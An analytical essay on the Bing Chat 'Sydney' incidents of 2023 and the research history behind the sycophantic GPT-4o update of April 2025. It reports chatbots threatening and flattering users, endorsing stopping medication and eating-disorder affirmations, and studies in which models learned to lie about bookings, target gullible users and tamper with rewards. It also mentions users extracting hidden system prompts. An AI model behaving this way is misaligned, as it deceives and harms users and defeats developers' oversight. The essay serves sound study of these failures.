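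Meanwhile the instructions to be positive are still at the top, but they make up less and less of the text. If they run to 600 words and the user and the chatbot together add 200 words a turn, the instructions are three-quarters of the text after one turn and a sixth after 15. A model doesn't weigh text simply by length, so these figures only illustrate the trend. The way to break the cycle is to delete the conversation and start again, which was the purpose of the cap. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* told users that they had to clear the context after each session so that the model "won't get confused".

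Roose's transcript contains good evidence that the chatbot was copying itself. The chatbot ended its 41st reply with three questions: "Do you believe me? Do you trust me? Do you like me?" It ended 16 of its last 21 replies with the same questions, including its answer about programming languages. Roose never asked them, so the chatbot can't have copied them from him.

The drift can also reverse, because the user's messages are part of the text too. Roose's apology ended the chatbot's angry replies at once. The *Avatar* user also tried to make peace, but did so while still contradicting the chatbot about the date, and the attempt failed.

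Long conversations would go wrong more often even without drift, because they contain more replies. If each reply had a 0.5% chance of being strange, whatever came before it, a conversation of 5 turns would have a 2.5% chance of containing a strange reply, and one of 60 turns a 26% chance. So the clustering of trouble in long sessions is weak evidence for drift. The length of each run of strange replies is much stronger evidence. The chatbot returned to its love for Roose in 15 replies in a row, which would practically never happen if the replies were independent. Perez and colleagues had measured a similar pattern in Gopher's dialogues a year earlier.

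Microsoft later identified another fault that would have made drift worse. In late February Parakhin announced a tagging system that let the model "disambiguate between different parts of the context". gHacks' *Bing Chat AI's new tagging system improves interactions significantly* (2023) explains that the old system sometimes confused these parts, especially the user's words and the chatbot's. A model that confuses the two may respond to its own outburst as if the user had written it.

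Some of Sydney's sentences are consistent with Parakhin's account. When Roose remarked that the conversation was pretty weird, it told him that this was normal "because you're not a human. You're a human." It also repeated many of his sentences with the roles reversed. For example, when he promised that he was not in love with it, it promised him that he was. However, a model could produce the same confusion for other reasons.

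### Why Bing and not ChatGPT?

Drift cannot fully explain Bing Chat's behavior, because every chatbot built on a language model continues from its own earlier replies. ChatGPT did too, but it was not known for threats or declarations of love. Something about Bing Chat must have made the first strange reply more likely, or recovery from it less likely.

Willison guessed that Microsoft had skipped a stage of training. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning based on people's ratings, and Willison at first assumed that Microsoft had done the same. The leaked instructions made him suspect that it had instead taken a new OpenAI model, given it written instructions on how to behave, and "let it loose".

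The evidence for this is circumstantial but fairly good. Bing Chat did use a newer model than ChatGPT, and OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft to train it more. The explanation also accounts for why the two products behaved differently, which drift alone doesn't. But neither company has published what training the early model received, and Willison inferred the gap in training from the fact that the model had a set of instructions. ChatGPT's successors have both, so having instructions doesn't rule out having had the training.

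The hidden instructions may also have contributed to the failure. Willison pointed to the instruction for Sydney to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". He thought the model was unlikely to have invented the leaked document, because several people had extracted practically the same text by different methods.

Sydney certainly drew on the instructions for its material. They describe its rules as "confidential and permanent", and it used those words to both von Hagen and Roose. Its confession to Roose largely rearranged the instructions. It said it was not really Bing, a system for "informative, visual, logical and actionable" responses, but Sydney, which was "creative, interesting, entertaining and engaging". Those phrases come almost word for word from two neighbouring lines of the document. The instructions also gave it a name to keep secret, which is a good premise for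 a story about a hidden self. They explain the content of the persona better than its temper, since the leaked text contains no instruction to insult anyone or fall in love. Nobody outside Microsoft could test the instructions' effect by running the same model without them.

Search results about the chatbot itself contributed to at least one failure, the threat to von Hagen. The reply shows the searches Bing Chat ran before making the threat, and it uses their results. On 14 February the technology site Ars Technica reported that Bing Chat "loses its mind" when given one of the site's articles, probably its report on the leak. Web search had created a new problem, because the chatbot could now read about its own misbehaviour, and every news story about Sydney gave it more examples of that behaviour to continue. But search results cannot explain the *Avatar* quarrel, and they had little to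 do with the love scene.

Roose and Willison also suspected that science fiction in the training data contributed. That is plausible, because many stories feature a computer that wants to be free. But the explanation is nearly impossible to test from outside, and it would apply to ChatGPT as well.

The three conversations probably went wrong for different reasons. Search results and a leading question are enough to explain von Hagen's. In the argument about *Avatar*, the chatbot built on its own mistake, and in Roose's conversation, the user coaxed it into a role that it then could not leave. Weak training is the only explanation that would have made all three failures more likely, and Microsoft has been least forthcoming about it.

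### The post on the first week

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* is mostly a progress report. It covers sports scores, broken links and requests for new features, and discusses the hostile conversations only in part of a section on chat. Microsoft did not mention threats, insults or declarations of love. It described the responses as "not necessarily helpful or in line with our designed tone" and, unlike Peter Lee after Tay, did not apologise.

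Microsoft began with the good news that 71% of "you" gave the answers a thumbs-up. It did not explain whether this meant 71% of users or 71% of ratings, or how many people rated anything. Either way, the figure is weak evidence about Sydney, because it covers Bing's answers in general, and most of those were about ordinary searches. If one conversation in 1,000 turned nasty (an invented rate) and every victim gave it a thumbs-down, the approval figure would fall by about a tenth of a percentage point. Some users would have given Sydney a thumbs-up because they enjoyed it, and Willison wrote that he had been laughing at the examples all day.

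Microsoft also reported that people were using the chat for "social entertainment", something "we didn't fully envision". This is the closest the post comes to a claim about foresight, and Microsoft presented it as a success, an example of new technology finding a market. The claim is not very convincing, because Microsoft's own instructions told the chatbot to be entertaining and listed poems, stories, songs and celebrity parodies among its abilities. Microsoft also knew from XiaoIce that people will talk to a chatbot for company. Perhaps the Bing team, who were building a search engine, did not expect people to spend two hours on it, but "didn't fully envision" could mean that Microsoft expected some of this use.

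Microsoft wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or "be prompted/provoked" into the wrong kind of reply. It said this could happen because long sessions can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and because the model sometimes reflects the user's tone. It added that this took "a lot of prompting", so most people would not run into it.

The first cause has held up well, and Parakhin's tagging system addressed a very similar problem. The second, that the chatbot reflected the user's tone, fits some conversations better than others. Roose confided in the chatbot, called himself a friend and said he liked it, so its affection may have partly reflected his tone. But the chatbot was abusive to the *Avatar* user even though that user was patient.

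The threshold of 15 questions does not fit the published examples. Von Hagen needed only one question. In the *Avatar* quarrel, the chatbot was accusing the user of wasting its time by about the eighth message that Willison quotes or describes, though he left some out. In another exchange he reprinted, a user showed the chatbot that it could not remember their last conversation, and the chatbot responded in distraught language, asking why it had to be Bing Search. The screenshots show five messages from the user, so even the cap of 17 February would have allowed this exchange. Microsoft may well have been right that most of the trouble occurred in long sessions, but its phrase "a lot of prompting" puts more of the responsibility on users than these cases justify.

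Long sessions were not especially rare either. *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) reports a Microsoft spokesperson's statement that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages, so one in ten had 15 or more. Two days after the first-week post, Microsoft added that about 1% had 50 or more. If "messages" includes the chatbot's own, 15 questions make 30 messages, and between 1% and 10% of conversations were that long. With the product about to go to millions of people, many conversations would fall in the range where Microsoft expected trouble.

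Microsoft proposed only mild remedies in the post. It said it "may need to add a tool" for starting afresh and was considering giving users more control over the tone. Two days later it imposed the cap, perhaps because of the reaction to Roose's column.

### Ribas's post and later remarks

On 21 February Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search and artificial intelligence, explained the product's design in *Building the New Bing*. OpenAI had shared its new model with Microsoft the previous summer, and Microsoft built a system called Prometheus around it. Prometheus turns a user's question into a series of searches and gives the results to the model, so that the model can answer from current information. Ribas calls this "grounding".

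Grounding addresses false answers by giving the model facts about rakes or release dates, but there is nothing to look up when somebody asks the chatbot how it feels. Ribas's account therefore suggests that Microsoft worked mainly on preventing inaccuracy, which critics of chatbots in search had warned about, and less on conversations that moved away from search. This is an inference from what he chose to describe, and Microsoft had certainly done other safety work.

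Ribas repeated the explanation that very long sessions confuse the model. He also wrote that Microsoft had learned more from two weeks with real users than from months of lab work. He meant this as praise for the preview, but it is also an admission that Microsoft had learned little in the lab. Whether that was avoidable depends on how Microsoft had tested.

The same day, the Bing team described the trouble as "a handful of cases" in Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, and wrote that such long and intricate chats "are not something we would typically find with internal testing". The plain reading is that Microsoft's testers did not usually hold conversations like Roose's, though they could have.

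As the scandal faded, Microsoft's leaders presented it as part of a success. After a month, Mehdi wrote in *The New Bing and Edge* of "an amazing 30 days". In May, Microsoft (2023) called real-world testing "critical to our success" and said it had allowed the company to offer the product to more people. Both statements may be true, but an outsider can't determine from them whether the company could have found Sydney sooner.

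### "Impossible to discover in the lab"

Scott made the strongest version of this argument when he told Roose that things like his conversation with Bing "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Microsoft wrote on the same day that it could not improve the product "solely in the lab", a weaker claim that hardly anyone would dispute.

Microsoft's explanation is hard to believe if taken literally. Roose typed in plain English for two hours, without special equipment or technical tricks, and a Microsoft employee with the same access could have done the same at any time after the summer of 2022. Unlike Tay's behaviour, Bing Chat's did not depend on a crowd of users.

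Testers can run enough conversations to have a good chance of finding a rare failure, even though there are endless things to talk about and they may never hit on the ones that go wrong. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of something that occurs once in N conversations, a tester needs about 3N conversations. If one long chat in 1,000 went the way of Roose's, 3,000 long chats would probably have revealed it. DeepMind had already shown how to generate dialogues by the thousand, with a second model asking the questions. Someone would still have had to recognise a declaration of love as a fault. Scott could fairly have said that the problem was easy to miss in the lab.

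The New York Times wrote in a report that SupplyChainBrain reprinted that Microsoft was "not quite ready" for the creepiness of open-ended personal conversations, though researchers in the field already knew about the issue.

Gupta's complaint from India, if authentic, contradicts the suggestion that nobody could have known of such hostility before the launch. It is still consistent with Scott's words, because it came from a field trial rather than a laboratory. Scott may not have known about the complaint, since Parakhin, who was closer to the product, evidently didn't.

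Microsoft's best defence, leaving aside any argument about lab testing, is that it opened Bing Chat to a limited group in order to find surprises, found one within a week, and restricted the product three days after Roose's chat. As far as anyone knows, the main harm was that some journalists were badly unsettled. This is roughly how a cautious release should work, but the defence would be stronger if the release had looked more like a trial. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of the incidents, observes that earlier chatbot mishaps came from research projects, whereas this one came from a product launch by one of the world's most valuable companies.

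Microsoft largely repaired the fault within a few weeks, which also suggests that it could have done so before the launch if its testers had looked for it. The tagging system was running within three weeks of the launch. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* took the higher limit in March as a sign that the system worked, and by June Microsoft allowed conversations twice as long as the ones it had blamed in February. Microsoft had changed several things at once, so no one can tell how much each contributed.

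Roose's transcript partly shows which problems Microsoft had looked for. Three times the chatbot began to write about something dangerous, such as making a deadly virus or obtaining nuclear codes, and a safety filter apparently replaced the message with a bland apology. The filter did not block any of the chatbot's declarations of love. The leaked instructions also required the chatbot to refuse jokes that could hurt a group of people. Microsoft had prepared for a chatbot that would say something hateful or help somebody commit a crime, the risks highlighted by Tay and most of the research since.

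## What was known about sycophancy before April 2025

Sydney had argued with people and threatened them, whereas the updated GPT-4o, two years later, agreed with nearly anything. Dinan's team had listed agreement as a danger in 2021, calling it the yea-sayer effect, but they were mainly thinking of chatbots that agreed with hateful remarks. Research on sycophancy began with the worry that a model trained on people's approval would learn to flatter them. In 2021 this was an argument without data, but by November 2024, five months before OpenAI's update, researchers had tested it with simulated thumbs-up ratings.

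### The eight-year-old with a trillion-dollar company

Ajeya Cotra made the argument in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, a guest post on the blog Cold Takes in September 2021. She asks the reader to imagine an eight-year-old who has inherited a $1 trillion company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can't check references and has to judge the candidates by an interview or a trial period. Some candidates are "saints", who want what is best for the child in the long run. Others are "schemers", who have plans of their own, or "sycophants", who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term. Any of them might get the job, because an eight-year-old can't tell a good business plan from one that only sounds good.

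The hiring process stands for training, and the candidates stand for the different models it could produce. The scores that guide training do not show how a model earned them. Cotra illustrates this with made-up objects called thneebs. If every thneeb in the training pictures is red, a model may learn to look for redness instead of the shape the programmers intended, and still score well. Similarly, a model that people score may learn to do what is good for them or what they approve of, and both earn the same score as long as people approve of what is good for them.

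People sometimes approve of the wrong things. Cotra's examples include a financial adviser model that puts customers into Ponzi schemes because the returns look wonderful, and a journalism model that invents outrageous stories because they attract readers. She expected people to notice some of these problems afterwards and rate the behaviour lower, but she thought it very unclear whether that would make the model honest or better at hiding what it did.

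Cotra named a mechanism for sycophancy three and a half years before the GPT-4o update, but she was writing about much more powerful systems that might design drugs or manage fortunes. Her post was far from a warning about ChatGPT, and none of her examples is a chatbot that tells somebody their bad idea is brilliant.

She also reported optimists' replies. Some doubted that models would have long-term goals. Others expected training to produce an honest model more easily than a flattering one, or thought that developers could reward models for exposing each other's bad behaviour. Many expected developers to get plenty of practice on milder versions of the problem first. The GPT-4o case partly supports this last reply, since the problem was mild and OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but companies can only learn from mild cases if they are looking for them.

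### Agreement on multiple-choice questions

Ethan Perez, who had led DeepMind's study of automatic red teaming, published the first large set of sycophancy measurements with a team at Anthropic in December 2022. Their paper, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, used test questions written by language models. In the sycophancy tests, an imaginary user gives a self-description that reveals an opinion, then asks the model to choose an answer to a question about politics, philosophy or research on language processing. The questions have no correct answers, so a model that ignored the user's opinion would match it only by chance.

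*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) summarises two of the findings. Among models of up to 52 billion parameters, larger ones repeated the user's opinion more often. Reinforcement learning from human ratings did not reduce this tendency and sometimes increased it. The second finding only partly fits Cotra's argument, because it means that models were already sycophantic without training on ratings.

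Wei's team at Google DeepMind ran the same tests on Google's PaLM models in August 2023. Going from 8 to 62 billion parameters increased sycophancy by 19.8%, and going from 62 to 540 billion added another 10.0%. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and good responses, had a larger effect than either increase in size, making the smallest model follow the user's opinion 26.0% more often.

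This kind of tuning doesn't involve asking anyone which answer they liked, so Cotra's mechanism can't explain the increase. Wei and colleagues suggested that the tuned models could not tell a user's opinions from their instructions. They had no firm explanation for the effect of size, though larger models may be better at working out which answer the user would choose.

The researchers also tested whether a model would agree with something it could tell was false. They wrote 2,500 wrong sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, and asked instruction-tuned models whether they agreed. All but the smallest rejected the sums almost every time. When the user claimed to believe the sum, every model tended to switch and agree.

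To reduce sycophancy, the team gave the models some extra training on invented examples in which the user's opinion had nothing to do with whether a claim was true. Afterwards, the larger models rejected the wrong sums almost every time, whatever the user said. The improvement on questions of opinion was modest, with the models following the user up to 10.0% less often. The extra training took 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest, so by the summer of 2023 a company could measure sycophancy and partly correct it in a few hours.

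In a footnote to the same paper, Wei and colleagues reported that ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard had not shown significant sycophancy in preliminary experiments, which they thought might be due to additional training data or to standing instructions. A reader at OpenAI might reasonably have concluded that sycophancy was a fault of research models that its product didn't share, but contrary evidence appeared about two months later.

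### What Sharma and colleagues found in commercial chatbots

In October 2023, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported tests on five assistants that people were using at the time: two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most of the tests used ordinary requests and free-form answers rather than multiple-choice questions. All five models are long out of date, but they were among the best available in 2023.

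In the test most like the later GPT-4o failure, the user asked for comments on a mathematical solution, an argument or a poem. Sometimes the user added "I really like the poem" or "I wrote the poem", and sometimes the opposite. The assistants were more positive about the same text when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.

The other tests concerned facts. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and changed it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer but said they were "really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%. Llama 2 had the largest drop and GPT-4 the smallest. In the last test, the user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis. The assistants often analysed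 the poem without correcting the error, even though each had named the right poet when asked directly.

Sharma's team then looked for the cause in the ratings. A developer usually pays people to compare pairs of replies and then trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict which reply they will choose. The preference model supplies the reward signal in reinforcement learning, so any bias in the raters' choices can get into the chatbot. The team took 15,000 of these comparisons from Anthropic's data and had GPT-4 describe each pair in terms of 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They fitted this formula to the raters' choices:

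P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Each φ is +1 if reply A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they do not differ. Each α measures how much raters care about that feature. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices not used to fit it, about as well as a preference model with 52 billion parameters.

Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted a rater's choice, but the largest effects of any single feature were only about six percentage points. This corresponds to an α of roughly 0.24, since σ(0.24) is about 0.56.

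Reinforcement learning can turn even a 56 to 44 preference for agreeable replies into a strong habit, because it doesn't copy the raters' proportions. If two replies are otherwise equal, the agreeable one always scores higher. In practice, replies are rarely equal in other ways, and the raters also favoured truthful ones.

The most quoted experiment used 266 common misconceptions. In each case, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment, and the experiment compared replies that agreed with replies that corrected the user. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a short, plain correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

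The 95% figure partly reflects a preference for fuller, better-written answers. The team had used a similar preference model to pick each agreeing reply as the best of 4,096 attempts, while the plain corrections gave no details. The 45% figure is stronger evidence of sycophancy because those corrections included explanations.

People did better than the preference model did at its worst. Five paid raters judged each pair without internet access, and they tended to choose the helpful correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. But the raters did not hold these misconceptions themselves, so although a persuasive reply could fool them, they had no reason to feel flattered by it. Someone who clicks thumbs-up in ChatGPT is rating an answer to their own question, possibly about their own poem or business plan, so the study probably understates the problem with such ratings.

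Sharma and colleagues found that optimizing a model for ratings sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it. When they generated up to 32 replies to each prompt and kept the one the preference model scored highest, two of their three measures of sycophancy fell. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more biased in its feedback and more likely to repeat users' mistakes. It was already sycophantic before that stage, so earlier training must have contributed too. The preference model favoured truthful answers more when the researchers put a request for truthfulness in front of the conversation it was scoring.

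Ratings were therefore one of several causes of sycophancy, and a developer in 2023 couldn't have calculated how much a given change to the ratings would affect it. Later findings complicate the account further. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models resist users' views better, and *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) traces one form of sycophancy to the earliest stage of training.

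### Training on simulated thumbs-up ratings

Two papers from 2024 examined model behaviour worse than flattery. Denison and colleagues studied whether a model that had learned to be sycophantic might go on to reward tampering, interfering with the process that produces its own score. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that Denison's team used a carefully designed sequence of training tasks and saw tampering only in very rare cases. The tampering research has little bearing on April 2025, because GPT-4o's fault was flattery and OpenAI did not report any tampering.

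Williams and colleagues' own experiments, which tested what a model would learn from customers' ratings, are much more relevant. Companies had mostly trained chatbots on the judgments of paid raters, but were increasingly interested in using ratings from their customers, which are free, fit the aim of satisfying users, and help to adapt the product to each person.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and put it through a repeated cycle:

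1. The model talks to simulated users, played by another language model.
2. The simulated users rate the conversations, and the best get a thumbs-up and the worst a thumbs-down.
3. Training makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely.
4. The new version of the model goes back to the users.

The team tested this in four settings, with conversations of one or two exchanges. In the first, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and gave good ratings if it supported them. In the second, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. In the third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their own views.

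Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles and became more extreme with further training. The therapist encouraged drug use and theft and advised users on how to go about them. The booking assistant falsely claimed to have made bookings, or tried to talk users out of travelling by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The political chatbot was fairly agreeable before training, and afterwards it strongly endorsed even the most extreme opinions. The team found a similar increase in harmful behaviour with Google's Gemma 2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters.

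Most people would not praise a therapist for encouraging them to steal, so the team repeated the therapy experiment with only a small share of users who would. Those users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they were just 2% of all users, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

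Suppose that 98 users in 100 reward good advice and the other two reward encouragement. A model that gives everybody good advice pleases 98 of them, and one that encourages everybody pleases two. A model that can tell the two groups apart can please all 100. That is a gain of only two users, but the other 98 are just as pleased as before, so training on ratings will tend to produce a model that treats the two groups differently.

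The obvious safeguards did not work well. The team made ordinary safety examples up to three-quarters of the training data, but the therapist's harmful behaviour barely declined. They also used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but the booking assistant switched from lying about bookings to discouraging people from making them, which was harder to detect.

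Standard tests also missed most of the harm. On two of Sharma's measures of sycophancy and a common test of toxic language, the harmful models often scored about the same as the original one. When only 2% of therapy users rewarded bad advice, the scores did not differ at all. Adding safety examples improved some of the scores without fixing the behaviour. A developer who relied on those tests could therefore have released a dangerous model.

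### How closely the experiment matched ChatGPT

The study by Williams and colleagues is the closest match to what OpenAI did, because both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the people having the conversations. Sharma's data came from paid raters comparing two replies. Williams and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model normally knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can only learn what pleases raters on average, whereas users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025), written after the update, quotes a similar point from John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left, who thought that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer.

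The paper also listed four reasons why users' ratings might mislead. Users enjoy having their views confirmed. They rate a reply at once, before its bad effects show. They can't see everything the chatbot does. And some may deliberately reward bad behaviour, a form of data poisoning. The second reason closely matches OpenAI's first explanation of the GPT-4o update, on 29 April 2025, when OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

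The experiment also differed greatly from what OpenAI did. Ratings were its only reward, and its aim was to see what would happen if a developer pursued them as far as possible. OpenAI added ratings to several other reward signals, including one that had been holding sycophancy in check. An engineer who had read the paper could reasonably have expected the other signals to prevent anything so extreme. They did prevent some of it, since the problem with GPT-4o was noticeable without research.

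The simulated users were also not fully realistic, and the researchers had designed them to reward harmful replies. Williams and colleagues admitted that one setting was unrealistic because users who took up a harmful habit enjoyed it straight away and rated the chatbot more highly for the rest of the conversation. They argued that this mattered less than it seemed, since their results required only a few such users. That is reasonable, but the experiment can't show how many of these users ChatGPT had or how often they clicked the thumbs-up button. Lambert had long wondered who regularly uses that button.

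The training methods probably differed too. Williams's team trained the chatbot directly on the ratings, while Lambert infers that OpenAI first trained a separate model to predict the ratings and used its predictions as a reward. This difference is probably minor. Williams's team expected the same problem with any training method, because the problem comes from the ratings, and they got similar results with a second method.

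The most important difference is that GPT-4o's failure was easy to notice. In the paper's most alarming result, a chatbot treated 98% of people well and harmed the rest, so almost nobody would notice. GPT-4o flattered people in general, and users were posting examples within days. This was closer to the paper's simpler political experiment, in which every user rewarded agreement and the model learned to agree with everybody.

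The paper therefore made this kind of failure foreseeable, and it identified the type of data that OpenAI was about to use. It did not predict the form the failure took or establish how much weight a developer could safely give users' ratings alongside other rewards. OpenAI had five months to read the paper but has not said whether the people who planned the update did so.

### OpenAI's own rule against sycophancy

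OpenAI had itself identified sycophancy as a problem in its *Model Spec*, a public document that describes how its models should behave. The company first published the document in May 2024 and expanded it to 63 pages on 12 February 2025, ten weeks before the GPT-4o update, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*. In a passage of the new version quoted in the article, OpenAI asks models to behave like a "firm sounding board" for users' ideas rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". The Decoder describes this as a response to criticism that chatbots were too agreeable.

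*Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, supports that account. OpenAI wrote that its models should give critical feedback when appropriate, and that people had asked for this. The rule counts as a public warning from OpenAI to itself, because a company has little reason to write a rule against something it thinks cannot happen. But OpenAI described flattery only as bad behaviour, without naming a trigger or connecting it to thumbs-up ratings.

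The examples in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in which the model is meant to tell the truth without preaching, show how hard the rule is to apply. If a user thinks the Earth is flat, the model should offer a friendly correction with evidence. If the user simply insists, it should restate the scientific consensus and add that it isn't there to persuade anyone. If a user takes fentanyl twice a week and asks whether that is bad, the model should explain the dangers and where to find help, without saying that it "cannot in good conscience" endorse the drug use.

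In other examples, the model is expected to show more warmth. When a user excitedly announces that they are going to be a lawyer, the model should share their excitement. A reply that congratulates them but asks whether they feel ready for all the work counts as a violation, because it plays down their joy. When a frustrated user says that they don't want to hear about both sides, the model may agree to argue from the user's perspective for the rest of the conversation. Each of these is defensible on its own, but a model trained mainly on such examples could still drift towards sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledged that its guidance on being approachable was still under development.

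OpenAI had also begun to test whether its models followed the document. The February announcement describes a set of difficult prompts, produced by models and human experts together, that were meant to cover each of the document's principles. OpenAI reported significant improvement over its best system of the previous May but said there was still plenty of room to improve. If the prompts covered the rule on sycophancy, OpenAI had a rough way to measure sycophancy.

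Yet OpenAI wrote after the update that none of the tests it used to decide on releases had specifically tracked sycophancy. Both statements can be true if the prompts measured general progress and had no role in deciding whether to launch. OpenAI also said that its ongoing research on two closely related problems, mirroring and emotional reliance (when people come to depend on a chatbot for emotional support), had not become part of the release process. There is little reason to doubt this admission, since it goes against OpenAI's own interest.

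### Complaints about the March update

The last warning came from users, many of whom disliked an update OpenAI had made to GPT-4o on 27 March 2025, four weeks before the update it later withdrew. eWeek's *ChatGPT’s Flattery Problem*, which relays a report by the technology site Ars Technica, mentions Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes. Users complained that the chatbot was relentlessly cheerful and did not push back even on their worst ideas. A copy of the Ars Technica article on the site Creative Collaboration, *Annoyed ChatGPT users complain about bot’s relentlessly positive tone* (2025), is dated 21 April, three days before OpenAI began to roll out the next update.

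The article also quotes OpenAI's caveat that its "production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". By then, both the Model Spec's rule against doling out praise and examples of ChatGPT doing it were public.

The March update was also an earlier, milder case in the same product. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, attributed the flattery to a series of updates, not just the last one. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. If the model had become slightly more flattering with each update, comparing a new version only with the previous one would have understated the total change.

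In OpenAI's defence, a few popular threads are poor evidence of what most people think. Even a hypothetical 5,000 upvotes would represent only one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. eWeek also reported that people had seemed to like relentlessly positive replies in the past. Most of the complaints it relayed were about an irritating tone, which is not obviously dangerous.

Users had specifically complained that the model failed to object to bad ideas, and OpenAI could have checked for this without knowing how many people were annoyed. The feedback test that Sharma's team published in 2023 would have been a good start. OpenAI could have given the old and new versions the same weak argument, said that the user wrote it, and compared how much each version praised it. Three days before the rollout, OpenAI had too little time to retrain the model, but enough to run that test and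 postpone the launch.

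## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday, and staff spent the weekend watching how people used it. On Sunday 27 April, Sam Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the chatbot's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025). He promised fixes, some of them that day.

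Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began to restore the previous model. On Tuesday Altman said that free users had the old version back and that paying subscribers would follow, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025). OpenAI published a short explanation late that day, and Joanne Jang, its head of model behaviour, answered questions on Reddit within hours of the rollback. OpenAI published a much longer explanation on Friday 2 May.

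Altman blamed more than one update for the flattery, but OpenAI's two explanations cover only the last. OpenAI said it had gone back to "the previous GPT‑4o version", which would normally mean the version of 27 March that users had already complained about. If so, OpenAI had removed the worst of the flattery and kept the milder kind. However, *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the restored model dated from November 2024.

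The fault came from training, but a change to the system prompt misled some people about the cause. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted the prompt before and after Sunday night, and Willison (2025) compared the two versions. The old one included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, had also written that the original system message had "unintended behavior effects". Willison at first believed that the "vibe" sentence had caused the problem, but OpenAI later told him that it had not, and other people had noticed that the sentence had been in the prompt for much longer. The new prompt was a stopgap until the old model was back.

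### Replies that users objected to

GPT-4o's most famous reply was to a Reddit user who proposed a business selling literal "shit on a stick". It called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and "genius", and congratulated the user on having thought through production, safety and marketing (reprinted in Willison, 2025). According to the user, GPT-4o also recommended putting $30,000 into the venture.

Another user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and gone on a "spiritual awakening journey". CNN (2025) reported that ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you", and said it honoured their journey. OpenAI declined to comment on this case, according to Gerken's BBC report, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*. A third user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. GPT-4o supplied them, including "I celebrate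 the clean burn of hunger", which *The User Is Always… a Genius!* quotes from Bloomberg.

People post screenshots like these because they are extreme, and some of the users were testing the chatbot with made-up problems. The tests are still fair, because the model couldn't distinguish a made-up eating disorder from a real one. But the screenshots don't show how often real users got such answers.

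A Fortune reporter's experience is better evidence about ordinary use. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) describes asking ChatGPT for feedback on ideas for an outline and being told that her material was "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". She admits that the praise felt good until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. If she had clicked thumbs-up straight away, OpenAI would have recorded only her initial pleasure.

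### How the new reward favoured flattery

OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments to a model separately, then combines them and evaluates the combined model. The April update included adjustments to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI wrote in its 2 May post that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

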